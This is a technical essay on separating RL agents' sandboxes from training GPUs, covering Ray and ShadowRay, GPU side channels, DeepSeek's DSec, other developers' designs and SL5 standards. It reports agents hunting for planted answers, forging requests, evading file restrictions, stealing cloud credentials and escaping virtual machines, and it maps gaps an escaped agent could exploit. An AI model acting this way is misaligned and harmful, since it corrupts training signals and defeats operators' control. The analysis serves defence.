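No public report appears to show an RL agent using any of these channels in training. The incidents at Alibaba and OpenAI involved network access, shared services, credentials and software flaws. OpenAI's agents could leave each other plain-text notes on a package mirror, so they had little reason to communicate through cache delays. Rowhammer is also poorly suited to a short rollout, because the vulnerable memory locations differ from card to card, and finding usable ones on an A6000 with ECC enabled took days.

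These obstacles could become smaller. Agents can run for longer than they used to, and the researchers have published much of their code. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used language models, mainly Claude, to write and debug their programs faster, although the ideas were their own. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. A timing channel creates no network traffic for a firewall to detect, and Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that a victim has very few ways to tell that someone is reading leftover memory.

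A developer who has left a package mirror or control plane open to agents should fix that first. Hardware leaks deserve more attention once the easier routes are closed, or when agents share GPUs with the trainer.

### Choosing a defence

The simplest precaution is to give each agent its own GPU, which prevents leaks that depend on sharing a chip. If NVLink connects the GPUs, the developer may have to give one tenant the whole linked group, an expense that server cards without NVLink avoid. The *GPUThor* tests found no bit flips on the L4 or L40, so on present evidence either is a better choice than an A4000 or A6000.

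Giving an agent its own GPU does not protect the host from *GPUBreach*, because the attack needs only one user. The researchers attacked GPUs attached directly to the host and did not test passthrough, which would probably limit the agent to root inside its virtual machine. Either way, the host should have the IOMMU and ECC enabled.

Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected memory errors, which may be a sign of Rowhammer. But on the cards tested in *GPUThor*, the error counter largely stopped increasing after a few thousand errors. Newer memory has stronger built-in protection against Rowhammer, but this protection can leak information. *Not so Refreshing* describes a side channel that arises from one such protection, refresh management.

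When a GPU passes from one user to the next, the system should clear both the GPU's local memory and its main memory. This takes little time and prevents leaks of leftover data, but it has no effect on timing channels between programs that run at the same time.

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine's data from the host's own software. NVIDIA's version assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single protected virtual machine, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, other tenants' data is not in the same memory banks. In RL training, protecting the trainer this way makes more sense than protecting the agent. An agent that escaped and became root on the trainer's host should then be unable to read the weights directly from memory, but it could still shut the machine down and use any credentials stored outside the protected virtual machine. *GPUThor* also cites research showing that communication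 between the CPU and GPU can leak data in confidential-computing systems.

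## Ray and the cluster networks that trust every machine on them

An agent that shares only a network with the trainer can't use the attacks on shared GPUs, but it may not need them, because some training software, notably Ray, accepts commands from any machine that can connect to it. Alibaba's ROLL uses Ray to spread its work over many machines.

### What Ray does

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which carry it out. A developer marks part of a Python program as a remote task. Ray finds a machine with the processors or GPUs the task needs, runs the task there and returns the result.

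Ray suits reinforcement learning (RL), whose steps need different hardware. Ray's documentation gives veRL and SkyRL as examples of RL frameworks that run on it.

Developers control a Ray cluster through a web dashboard, a service for submitting jobs and a client for interactive work. According to Ray's *Security* page, anyone who can reach these services' network ports has complete access to the cluster and can run any code on it. Ray's components also exchange Python objects in a format that can execute code when loaded, so even internal data has to come from trusted machines.

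Ray's maintainers therefore leave security to whoever operates the cluster. They tell operators to keep Ray on an isolated network, run only trusted code on it, and use separate clusters for workloads that need isolation from each other. Ray can run several jobs on one cluster but is not designed to protect them from one another.

### Why a sandbox on Ray's network is a design flaw

If an agent's sandbox can reach the ports of a Ray cluster that has no authentication, the agent can submit untrusted code as a job, and Ray will run it on a worker node. The job could use that node's GPUs and read any weights or credentials available to Ray's processes.

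The mistake is in the network layout. The agent would not have to escape from its sandbox, so putting the sandbox in a microVM would make no difference. Patching wouldn't help either, because each component would be working as its developers intended.

ROLL uses Ray, so unauthenticated access to Ray could explain the mining during ROME's training, if the GPUs used for mining were on training hosts. This is conjecture, because Alibaba has not said whether the sandboxes could reach Ray's ports or whether Ray required authentication.

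### The ShadowRay campaigns

Criminals have already used Ray in this way on clusters they found exposed to the internet. They were outsiders rather than AI agents, but their attacks show what code can do once it reaches Ray's ports.

In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale, the company that maintains it, fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray did not require authentication to submit jobs. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10 but marks it as disputed, because Anyscale did not consider it a vulnerability. Many security scanners ignore disputed entries, so companies could be exposed without receiving a warning.

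In March 2024 the security company Oligo Security reported that intruders were exploiting the flaw and named it ShadowRay. The earliest intrusion it found dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE record came out. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

Estimates of the scale vary. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, which could both be true because a cluster contains many machines. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts on 28 March 2024, which fits the lower figure better.

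The intruders mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. They also had access to database passwords, SSH keys, cloud accounts and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. On one cluster, the software that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator rights over the Kubernetes API. Much of Oligo's evidence shows only what intruders could have taken, although job histories did show them copying password hashes. Oligo also warned that they could have tampered with models during training, but described no confirmed case.

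A second campaign came to light in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. Some of these servers were honeypots, which researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

Individual clusters were still valuable. One had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server had access to a network file store with a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found that attackers had stolen database credentials.

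After getting into a cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every active machine. An agent with the same access could do this too, so one reachable port can expose all of a cluster's GPUs. Ray's monitoring was also unreliable after a break-in. On one cluster, the dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use, which Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute to a hidden miner. To notice the miner, an operator would have needed a monitor outside the training software, as the training team at Alibaba did.

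### Anyscale's reply

Anyscale argued that Ray's purpose is to run code for remote users. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) said that the missing authentication was not a vulnerability "or even a bug", and used one of the other four flaws to explain why. A malformed request to the dashboard could run code, but anyone able to send that request could also just ask Ray to run the same code. By this reasoning, the flaw gave an attacker no new power, and the security boundary was the network around the cluster.

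Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it and neglect to secure their networks. It still promised to add authentication as an extra layer of defence. After Oligo's report, Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool to check for open ports. It warned that the tool could miss some open ports, for example when a firewall redirects traffic from a different port.

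Anyscale's description of the boundary is accurate and is the right one to apply to agents, because a sandbox that can send Ray a request is already inside. But Ray's defaults and examples made the boundary easy to get wrong. Oligo pointed out that the official Kubernetes guide encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. This leaves the firewall as the only protection, though it does not by itself expose the dashboard to the internet.

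A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, showed that even a correctly configured firewall may not be enough. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), a malicious website or advertisement could use a developer's Firefox or Safari browser to send commands to Ray on the developer's machine. The firewall didn't block these commands because the browser was already behind it. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025, but attackers were exploiting unpatched copies the following summer. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that on 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it.

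### What authentication adds

Version 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication. When it is enabled, every node and user of a cluster needs the same secret token, and Ray rejects requests without it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called the feature "opt-out", but Ray's *Token Authentication* page lists "disabled" as the default. Operators who upgraded without changing the setting gained no protection from it.

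Ray 2.59 turned authentication on by default for new local clusters. Version 2.61 extends this to all clusters, including those that span many machines, although in mid-November 2026 Ray's documentation still described that step as a future change.

A token would stop an agent that could reach Ray's ports but had no credentials. It does much less against an agent that has escaped and taken over a node, because every node has a copy of the token and the agent can use it to run code on the others. By default, Ray stores the token in plain text, and the token does not expire. Ray also sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. For these reasons, Ray's maintainers still require an isolated network.

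Some platforms build in more of this protection. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 isolates Ray clusters on the network and requires authentication by default. Ray can also use Kubernetes permissions to control which users can access a cluster, instead of giving everyone the same token.

### High-speed training networks

Ray coordinates the work, but large training jobs often move weights and other data between GPUs over a separate high-speed network. These networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine access another's memory directly. RDMA runs on InfiniBand, a type of network common in large computing clusters, or on Ethernet.

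The basic RDMA protocols are also designed for networks where every machine is trusted. A request to use a block of memory must include the right key, but the protocols send keys and data unencrypted, so anyone who can observe the traffic can read both. The key also does not prove who sent the request. Operators can add encryption, and some network cards can encrypt RDMA traffic over Ethernet without using the main processor.

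Partitioning limits which machines can communicate. On InfiniBand, a central manager assigns each network port to one or more partitions, and two ports can exchange data only if they share one. Virtual networks serve a similar purpose on Ethernet. Partitioning can stop sandbox hosts from reaching trainers, but it does not protect machines in the same partition from each other.

The safest choice is to give sandboxes no access to the RDMA network. An ordinary network is fast enough for their commands, text and files.

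### Google's separate sandbox layer

*High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, Google's tutorial for its managed Kubernetes service (GKE), uses Ray for the training loop but runs agent code elsewhere. The example trains a small Qwen coding model with GRPO on one bug from Django, a Python web framework.

A Ray worker with a GPU runs the model, which writes a script to fix the bug. A second Ray task sends a request to a router, which assigns it a gVisor sandbox from a pool of ten already running. The sandbox runs the script for up to 60 seconds. Ray receives the result, converts it to a reward and deletes the sandbox. The sandboxes run as an ordinary user, without special privileges, on machines reserved for gVisor.

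Speed is one reason for this design. Starting a new container for each attempt would overload the Kubernetes control plane, while the router can supply a waiting sandbox in under 200 milliseconds.

Google also gives two security reasons. First, gVisor shields the kernel that ordinary containers share with their host from agent code. Second, because the machines are separate, an escape would not lead directly to the trainer's GPUs.

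The second reason is that an agent could steal cloud identity tokens. A cloud machine can request a temporary token from its provider's metadata server to prove its identity to other cloud services, so developers don't have to store passwords on the machine. But the server may also give a token to agent code running in a container on that machine. The agent could then do whatever the machine's identity allows, such as reading a storage bucket that contains checkpoints. OpenAI's agents obtained cloud credentials this way in July 2026.

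A separate kernel does not prevent this, because asking for a token is an ordinary network request. Google's tutorial therefore adds a network rule that blocks the metadata server's address. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, Ray's maintainers recommend a setting that lets the metadata server's replies reach the host but not the containers on it.

### Gaps in the example configuration

Google's separation is sound, but the tutorial's network rule is much too permissive for a real training system. It lets sandboxes connect to every address except the metadata server's, which would include the Ray head node, whose dashboard listens on every interface. The tutorial uses Ray 2.55.1, which has authentication off by default, and does not turn it on. The router also accepts unauthenticated requests.

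An agent in one of these sandboxes might therefore be able to submit a job to Ray without escaping the sandbox. This depends partly on the cluster's network software, since some versions do not apply address rules of this kind to traffic between containers. The rule may also have no effect, because it applies to containers with a particular label, and the sandbox template uses that label only to choose a machine. Unless GKE adds the label to the containers automatically, even the metadata server would remain reachable. Amazon's no-internet label had a similar problem.

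These gaps are easy to close. Ray always starts the exchange, so an operator can block all connections from the sandboxes to Ray without interrupting training. If agents do need to call the trainer, the operator can allow one narrow route. DeepSeek permits only a single path between its sandboxes and trainers.

A stricter design would put the sandboxes in a different Kubernetes cluster from the training machines. Google Cloud similarly considers running several Ray clusters inside one Kubernetes cluster sufficient only for trusted code and teams that trust each other. With separate Kubernetes clusters, an agent that gained control of the sandboxes' control plane also could not use it to start workloads on the training machines.

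### Ray's own sandboxes

Ray now has an experimental sandbox feature that also uses gVisor but runs the sandboxes directly on Ray's worker nodes, so it needs no separate service. One node can hold hundreds of sandboxes.

| | Google's tutorial | Ray Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Where agent code runs | Machines reserved for gVisor | Ray worker nodes |
| Network access in the basic set-up | Every address except the metadata server, as the rule is written | None |
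| What an escape reaches first | A machine outside the Ray cluster | A machine inside the Ray cluster |

Ray's network defaults are safer than those in Google's example. A sandbox has no network access unless the developer asks for it. The "public" setting allows internet access but blocks the metadata server and the usual address of the Kubernetes API. If Ray can't install these rules, it doesn't start the sandbox, which avoids the failure Amazon found.

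The "host" setting gives a sandbox access to everything its node can reach, including every Ray port, and the maintainers recommend it only for trusted code. With the "public" setting, Ray does not keep a list of its own nodes to block. Sandboxes are kept from reaching the nodes only because nodes normally have internal addresses, which are blocked by default. A developer who allows access to the whole internal network, perhaps to reach a package mirror, also opens Ray's ports unless another rule blocks them.

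Sharing a node also makes outside controls less useful. With the "public" setting, traffic from a sandbox leaves through the same network connection as traffic from the Ray worker, so a Kubernetes network rule can't block one and allow the other.

An operator can limit the sandboxes to Ray workers without GPUs to keep agent code off the GPUs. But those workers still belong to the Ray cluster and need its token. An agent that escaped its sandbox could use the token to run code on the GPU workers. On Google's separate machines, an escaped agent would not find a Ray token unless the operator had put one there.

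## DeepSeek's separation of agent sandboxes from training GPUs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes in production and keeps their agent code away from the trainer, as Google's tutorial does in an example with ten. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a September 2026 paper by the company's engineers, reports that the DSec platform has run the sandboxes for training and evaluating DeepSeek's models from V3.2 to V4.1.

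DeepSeek trusts its GPU servers, which run the training software, but not the sandboxes, which run code written by models and may connect to outside networks. DeepSeek puts the two on separate networks, and the only permitted path between them goes through DSec's API server.

### How a request reaches a sandbox

Training software on a GPU server requests a sandbox by calling a Python library. The request specifies the sandbox's type, software image, processor and memory limits, maximum idle time, and permitted network services.

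The API server receives the request, and an identity service checks that the caller is allowed to make it. A placement engine then rules out machines that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware, samples a few of the others at random and picks the least busy. On that machine, a program called the edge refuses the request if the machine has no room. Otherwise it prepares the disk, applies the network rules and starts the sandbox.

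Later commands take a similar route, from the API server to the edge and then to a proxy inside the sandbox, which passes them to a shell session.

For these commands, the trusted side sends requests and the sandbox only responds. An agent doesn't need to open a connection to a GPU server, so DeepSeek can block all such connections. As long as the block held, an agent couldn't reach even a trainer with an unauthenticated Ray port.

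The API server is an obvious target because it handles both requests from trusted machines and output from untrusted ones. A flaw in it could let an agent cross from one network to the other. The library that reads the replies on the GPU servers should be secured just as carefully, because an agent controls much of what those replies contain.

Agents can hold accounts on the identity service, and with the right permissions they can create projects, pass on part of their resource quota and give permissions to others. No account can grant a permission it lacks, and a new project can't exceed its parent's limits. How much an agent can do therefore depends on what it was originally granted. Accounts with too many permissions helped OpenAI's agents take over a cluster.

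### Four types of sandbox

| Type | Typical use | Separation from other sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Function call (FnCall) | Short programs, compiling, GPU code | A container that many tasks use in turn |
| Container | Software engineering, general tool use | Its own container, with a shared kernel |
| MicroVM | Security tasks, computer use | Its own kernel, using Firecracker |
| Full virtual machine | Android, desktop graphics | Its own complete operating system |

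The training software has to choose the type of sandbox, so the sandbox's strength depends on someone's judgement about the task. Most sandboxes are containers or microVMs. A one-week sample from early 2026 included more than 1.5 million containers and 390,000 microVMs.

FnCall has the weakest isolation. It avoids the delay of starting a new container for each task, but DeepSeek's engineers describe the clean-up between tasks as "best-effort", so one task might leave behind something that a later task can access.

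DSec runs its containers inside a QEMU virtual machine, so a hypervisor separates the agent from the physical host, as with microVMs. The main advantage of microVMs over these containers is that they protect agents from each other. A container escape exposes every other container in the same virtual machine, including rollouts that are supposed to be independent.

Hypervisors can fail too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI cybersecurity model escaped from a QEMU virtual machine three times.

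### What the stronger boundary costs

One unit of DSec has about 160 machines, with 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory. It creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, nearly as many as Amazon's service created in two weeks. At the peak, about 380,000 sandboxes run at once, an average of roughly 2,400 per machine. Each machine can run this many because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request.

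DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine without trouble. At those densities, 380,000 sandboxes would need about 119 machines with containers or 475 with microVMs.

The real difference may be smaller, because the engineers present both figures as loads they have observed, and a machine might be able to run more of either type. In a one-day sample, a single machine peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, a ratio of two. A microVM needs more memory partly because it may keep its own copy of files that the host has already loaded. In a test, DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% by letting microVMs share one copy.

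Even a fourfold increase in the cost of sandboxes might be affordable. Amazon's sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as its GPUs, and four times that would be about 7–16%. The comparison is rough because Amazon packs its machines much less tightly, but it suggests that a developer could use microVMs for every task without sandboxes becoming the main expense.

Tencent, another Chinese technology company, chose gVisor, a cheaper option between the two. In a post published by gVisor (2026), Tencent's engineers explain that gVisor can run inside a regular virtual machine. They overstate the difference when they say microVMs need physical servers, because some cloud providers let customers run one virtual machine inside another.

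### Moving the control loop off the GPU machines

An agent's control loop passes actions and results between the model and the sandbox. In earlier versions of DeepSeek's system, this loop ran inside the GPU training pod, a group of containers that also held the inference server and the RL software. The agent's commands already ran outside the pod, on DSec. But the loop had to process whatever the sandbox sent back, so a flaw in the loop could have let an agent run code in the same pod as the model's weights. The five frameworks that Zhang and colleagues criticise also build this kind of control into the training program.

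With DeepSeek-V4.1, the engineers moved the loop to DSec and split it into two parts, both outside the GPU training pod. An agent sandbox holds the agent's tools and scaffold (the agent framework). A separate worker container manages the sandbox and controls the rollout.

DeepSeek made this change because its cluster often stops training jobs to make better use of its GPUs. Previously, when a job stopped, the control loop was lost, but the sandbox survived with all the agent's changes. Restarting a command could repeat its side effects, so the training software kept a log and reused the recorded results to work out where the rollout had stopped. Now the complete rollout state stays on DSec. While the GPU job is stopped, DSec pauses the sandboxes to free their memory, and the job reconnects when it restarts.

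The engineers do not present the move as a security measure. This is encouraging, because even a developer who cares only about speed and reliability may have good reason to keep the control loop away from the trainer. It also means the separation could be fragile. If DeepSeek stopped interrupting its jobs, it would lose its stated reason for the design, and a later team might put the loop back to simplify the system. A code comment or a written security requirement would make that less likely.

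DeepSeek moved the scaffold into the same sandbox as the agent's tools to improve reliability, but this may also create a security problem. That sandbox holds part of the official record of the rollout, so an agent that tampered with the scaffold might be able to alter the record that the trainer learns from. How serious this is depends on how much the worker container records independently, which DeepSeek has not explained.

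The control loop also needs a steady supply of actions from the model, which runs on the trusted side. If the loop requests them, DeepSeek has to allow some traffic from the sandbox side to the GPUs. The statement that a restarted GPU job reconnects to the rollout suggests that the GPU side may open the connection instead. That would be safer, because DeepSeek could still block every connection initiated from the sandbox side.

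### What the agents did

DeepSeek's engineers saw agents look for answers that the platform had left in their sandboxes. Some searched the logs of the program that runs their commands, or tried to send that program forged user requests. Others tried to replace the shell, which could have let them avoid checks or change later commands.

The engineers then restricted access to these files and connections. One agent tried to get around the restriction through a little-used filesystem feature. The attempt corrupted the filesystem's internal records and forced it to shut down. The agent was apparently only looking for an answer, but the result was similar to sabotage.

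Agents also looked for answers outside their sandboxes. They scanned the network for package mirrors and used package services to download existing versions of the code they were supposed to write. DeepSeek's engineers conclude that they can't reliably tell from the final output whether an agent solved the task as intended.

Some of the damage came from ordinary mistakes. One agent searched every file on its system for a piece of text and read a special file that triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. Another was meant to attack a separate virtual machine but ran the attack inside its own container, which also crashed the kernel. A third ran a command that never stops printing, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of its output.

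Crashes can also affect what a model learns. When a shared kernel crashes, other agents lose their work. If the trainer then scores their unfinished attempts as failures, it discourages actions that may have been correct. DeepSeek's engineers acknowledge that outages can corrupt rewards in this way. Amazon's trainer retries grading if it detects that an infrastructure failure interrupted the first attempt.

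### The new rules and their limits

DeepSeek uses AppArmor, a Linux security feature, to control which files an agent's programs can read or change and which internal connections they can use. The rules apply even when the agent runs as root inside its sandbox.

DSec filters each sandbox's network traffic using eBPF, a way of running checks inside the kernel. The filter rejects any connection not on the task's allowlist. The training software can allow PyPI, the main source of Python packages, while blocking npm, its JavaScript equivalent. It can also change the list during a task, for example if the agent needs downloads only at the start.

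This is much stricter than the rule in Google's tutorial, which allows every address except one. But the filter controls only which services an agent can contact, so an agent with access to a package service may still be able to download a newer release that contains the answer. DeepSeek also runs package mirrors and has not disclosed whether agents can leave traces on them for other agents to find.

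The kernel that the containers share enforces their AppArmor rules, so an agent that took control of that kernel could turn the rules off for every container in the virtual machine.

DeepSeek's engineers write that the controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering kernel bugs. They plan to keep monitoring agents and strengthening the platform as models change. They do not report how often agents misbehaved, or whether incidents became rarer after the new rules.

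Their experiments don't answer these questions either. On a separate cluster of ten machines, the engineers measured how quickly sandboxes started, how much memory and disk traffic they used, and how much they slowed each other down. They did not test whether an agent could escape its sandbox or reach the GPU network, and they did not evaluate the connection with the training software. The network separation is a sound design, but the only public evidence for it is a description of how it should work.

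Testing would be valuable because even a very low failure rate could produce frequent failures at DeepSeek's scale. If, for illustration, one sandbox in a million had a serious failure, DeepSeek would expect about three a day at 3 million sandboxes a day. If failures were independent, only about one day in 20 would pass without any. To expect one failure a year, DeepSeek would need a rate below one in a billion. Real failures would probably come in clusters, because agents trained on the same rewards tend to learn the same tricks.

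The type of sandbox affects how much damage each failure does. Three kernel crashes would end three rollouts in microVMs, but could end as many as 9,600 in containers if all 3,200 containers on a machine shared one kernel. DeepSeek has not disclosed how many virtual machines hold the containers on each machine. In its tests, the virtual machine had half as many processor cores as the physical machines that ran microVMs. If production machines each have two virtual machines of that size, the total would be closer to 4,800. The engineers say that isolating users from each other limits the damage from kernel faults, but somewhat reduces how many sandboxes fit on a machine.

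### What the two sides still share

The API server is the only permitted path between GPU servers and sandboxes, but both sides rely on the same kind of storage. DSec keeps its software images on 3FS, DeepSeek's distributed filesystem, which the engineers chose partly because it already supported their training jobs. All of DSec's units share one 3FS installation. If that installation also holds model checkpoints, a flaw in 3FS or its permissions could expose the checkpoints to an escaped agent, much as OpenAI's package mirror connected sandboxes to systems they were not supposed to reach.

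The design reduces this risk by giving sandboxes their images as read-only layers and writing any changes to a local disk. An agent would also have to escape its sandbox before it could use the software that connects to 3FS. An agent in a container, though, might only need to take over the surrounding virtual machine, because the container software there has to read images from 3FS. That connection's permissions would determine what the agent could do next, but DeepSeek has not described them.

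The storage servers also use RDMA network cards. If the sandbox machines connect to the same high-speed network, DeepSeek has to make sure an escaped agent can't use it to reach the trainer.

DeepSeek also uses agents to build many of its training environments, which it saves as snapshots for other agents to start from. The agents that build them have separate accounts, and DSec removes leftover data so that answers do not end up in the finished environment. An internal platform checks each environment's quality. These precautions are useful because a harmful change in one snapshot could affect every rollout that used it.

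DSec also runs some agent code on GPUs, mostly short GPU programs, which it compiles on CPUs to save GPU time. If the task measures speed, the program gets a GPU partition to itself; otherwise, several containers may share a GPU. Partitions do not block every leak between programs, and containers sharing a GPU this way have even less protection from each other. These programs also run as FnCall tasks, which have the weakest isolation on the platform, even though GPU code can attack the driver directly. DeepSeek has not disclosed whether these machines also train models.

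Sandboxes in the cloud may share less with the trainer. When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% full, DSec sends some new containers to rented virtual machines, which read their images from a separate copy in the cloud. Sandboxes there have no obvious need to connect to DeepSeek's main storage.

### Other developers' designs

Other developers have drawn the boundary in different places. Moonshot AI, for example, used a system called AgentENV to train its Kimi K3 model.

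| System | Boundary around agent code | Separation from the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's DSec | Four types, mostly containers and microVMs | Separate networks with one permitted path |
| Moonshot's AgentENV | MicroVMs | A separate service, with the network left to the operator |
| InfiX AI's sandboxes | MicroVMs | Separate networks with a relay between them |
| Amazon's Sandman | Containers that run as root | Separate machines in the same cluster |
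| NVIDIA's ProRL Agent | Containers that run as an ordinary user | A separate service, usually on the same supercomputer |

Moonshot had the same trouble with containers as DeepSeek but responded differently. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report in the engineering newsletter codepointer, aggressive agents had caused kernel crashes and deadlocks in container sandboxes. Moonshot therefore ran K3's agents in microVMs, where they could mount disks or start their own containers without touching a shared kernel. It created more than 51 million of these sandboxes for training and evaluation.

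That number suggests that microVMs are practical at very large scale. AgentENV reduces the resources they use by pausing a sandbox while it waits for the model's output, which can take up about 98% of the sandbox's lifetime. Saving the sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds, and resuming it takes 49 milliseconds. A paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory, so operators can allocate a machine's sandboxes far more memory in total than the machine has. Moonshot's report gives a ratio of up to 6.5, and kvcache-ai's *AgentENV* page gives 9.6.

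AgentENV can also copy a sandbox for grading, which prevents the grader from changing the original. But the copy includes anything the agent has tampered with. Amazon's method of applying the agent's patch in a clean sandbox is safer for coding tasks.

Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates AgentENV's public release to 27 July 2026. Anyone who adopts it has to provide the network separation. AgentENV requires a key for each request but does not encrypt traffic, so kvcache-ai warns users to keep it on a trusted network or add encryption. An agent that could observe this traffic might steal the key and control other sandboxes. Moonshot calls K3's training "co-located", apparently meaning that generation and training share GPUs.

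InfiX AI's design is the closest to DeepSeek's. *InfiX-V1* describes a relay called the Rollout Hub, which sits between the sandboxes' network and the GPUs' network. The relay forwards each request only after receiving all of it. InfiX AI adopted this method to prevent lost messages, and none failed in its stress tests. Such a relay could also check requests before they reach the GPUs, but InfiX AI does not report doing this.

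InfiX AI is unusual in giving security as a main reason for its sandbox design. It uses microVMs and network rules, and takes steps to keep credentials away from agents. Like DeepSeek, it has not published a test of its defences. It also has much less experience than DeepSeek. It has created about 100,000 sandboxes, which DSec would create in less than an hour at its average daily rate.

At Amazon, Yan and colleagues still run each agent's control loop inside the training job, as a Ray worker, along with the software that creates sandboxes. If Kubernetes deletes the trainer's pod, it also removes the sandboxes. This prevents abandoned sandboxes from wasting resources, but an interrupted job loses its unfinished rollouts. The design also keeps software that handles agents' output close to the trainer, an arrangement that DeepSeek gave up.

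Fitting more sandboxes on each machine is a weak reason to choose containers over microVMs at Amazon. Each sandbox reserves all the memory it might need, so one common type of machine has room for only 21. A Firecracker microVM adds less than 5 MB of overhead, according to codepointer, so 21 of them would need little extra memory. The need for physical servers or nested virtual machines is still the harder problem with microVMs.

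Yan and colleagues tried nested virtual machines when they compared Sandman with CubeSandbox, a microVM system from Tencent. CubeSandbox restored a small sandbox in 0.08 seconds, while Sandman took 2.18 seconds to create a larger one. But even in CubeSandbox's most successful large test, about 9% of requests failed. The researchers caution that they may not have configured it well, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how reliable microVMs would be after more work.

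NVIDIA built ProRL Agent for shared supercomputers, where administrators often forbid Docker because it requires powers equivalent to root. Zhang and colleagues instead use Singularity, which runs each container as an ordinary user's process. An agent can appear to be root inside the container and install packages, but it has no root powers on the host. The trainer sends tasks to a separate rollout service and receives finished rollouts and rewards, so the two can run on different machines. The researchers separated them for efficiency and easier maintenance.

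These containers still share the host's kernel, and blocking their access to outside networks is optional. An agent that escaped without becoming root would have the permissions of the researcher who started the job. On a supercomputer, those permissions often include access to a shared filesystem, where the researcher may keep checkpoints and login keys. Running rollouts under a separate account that can't read those files would limit the damage without new hardware.

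## What published security frameworks say about isolating model-run code

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon each decided for themselves how far to separate agents' code from the trainer. Published security frameworks could set a minimum for everyone, but many were originally designed to stop people from stealing model weights. Such a framework might protect the weights well and still let thousands of agents share a package mirror. For training systems, it matters whether the framework also treats model-run code as a possible attacker inside the cluster.

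Only plans for the highest level of security come close to forbidding an arrangement like OpenAI's package mirror, which connected the company's sandboxes to each other and to the internet. Developers are not expected to reach that level until 2028 or 2029.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

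| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

These attackers are all people. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 ways to attack. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report being summarized. In one of the attacks, someone uses a prompt to make the software around a model run code, but the attacker is still a person who wants the weights.

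OpenAI's agents are hard to place on this scale. They seem comparable to a well-funded group because there were many of them and they found previously unknown flaws. But they started with command-line access inside the research environment, which an outside group would have had to break in to get.

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use the model. For SL5, they also propose completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave a network that holds weights.

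A bandwidth limit is the best protection against theft of the weights because they are large, but it does very little to protect credentials, grading code or the independence of rollouts. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying the 61 GB of weights in Qwen3-32B would take about ten weeks. A 2-kilobyte signing key could be sent in a fifth of a second, and so could a note asking other agents for a missing file.

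An isolated SL5 network would not have allowed a mirror connected to both the internet and the machines that held the weights. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the agents could reach any machines that held weights. If they couldn't, RAND's measures for protecting weights would have had little relevance to the mirror.

### The SL5 drafts

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, runs a task force that is turning RAND's top security level into a technical standard. The task force has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel (IST, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), adapts a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST.

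The draft addresses model-run code more directly than RAND's levels do. It treats a misaligned or compromised model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. The comparison to an insider is fair because an agent in a sandbox already has some legitimate access.

The proposed network covers the development, training and deployment of protected models, and no part of it is publicly accessible. The proposal does not yet settle whether separate sites can safely be connected by a network. If they cannot, a developer training one model at several sites would have to carry data between them on physical media. A mirror that fetched packages from public registries on demand would not fit such a design.

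The standard is less clear about how to separate sandboxes from the trainer, because both could be inside the same protected network. NIST's underlying boundary control also covers "key" internal connections, but the operator decides which ones are key. The June 2026 revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. This order is sensible, since a developer can replace sandbox software in weeks but not a data centre, though the part most relevant to agents is likely to come later.

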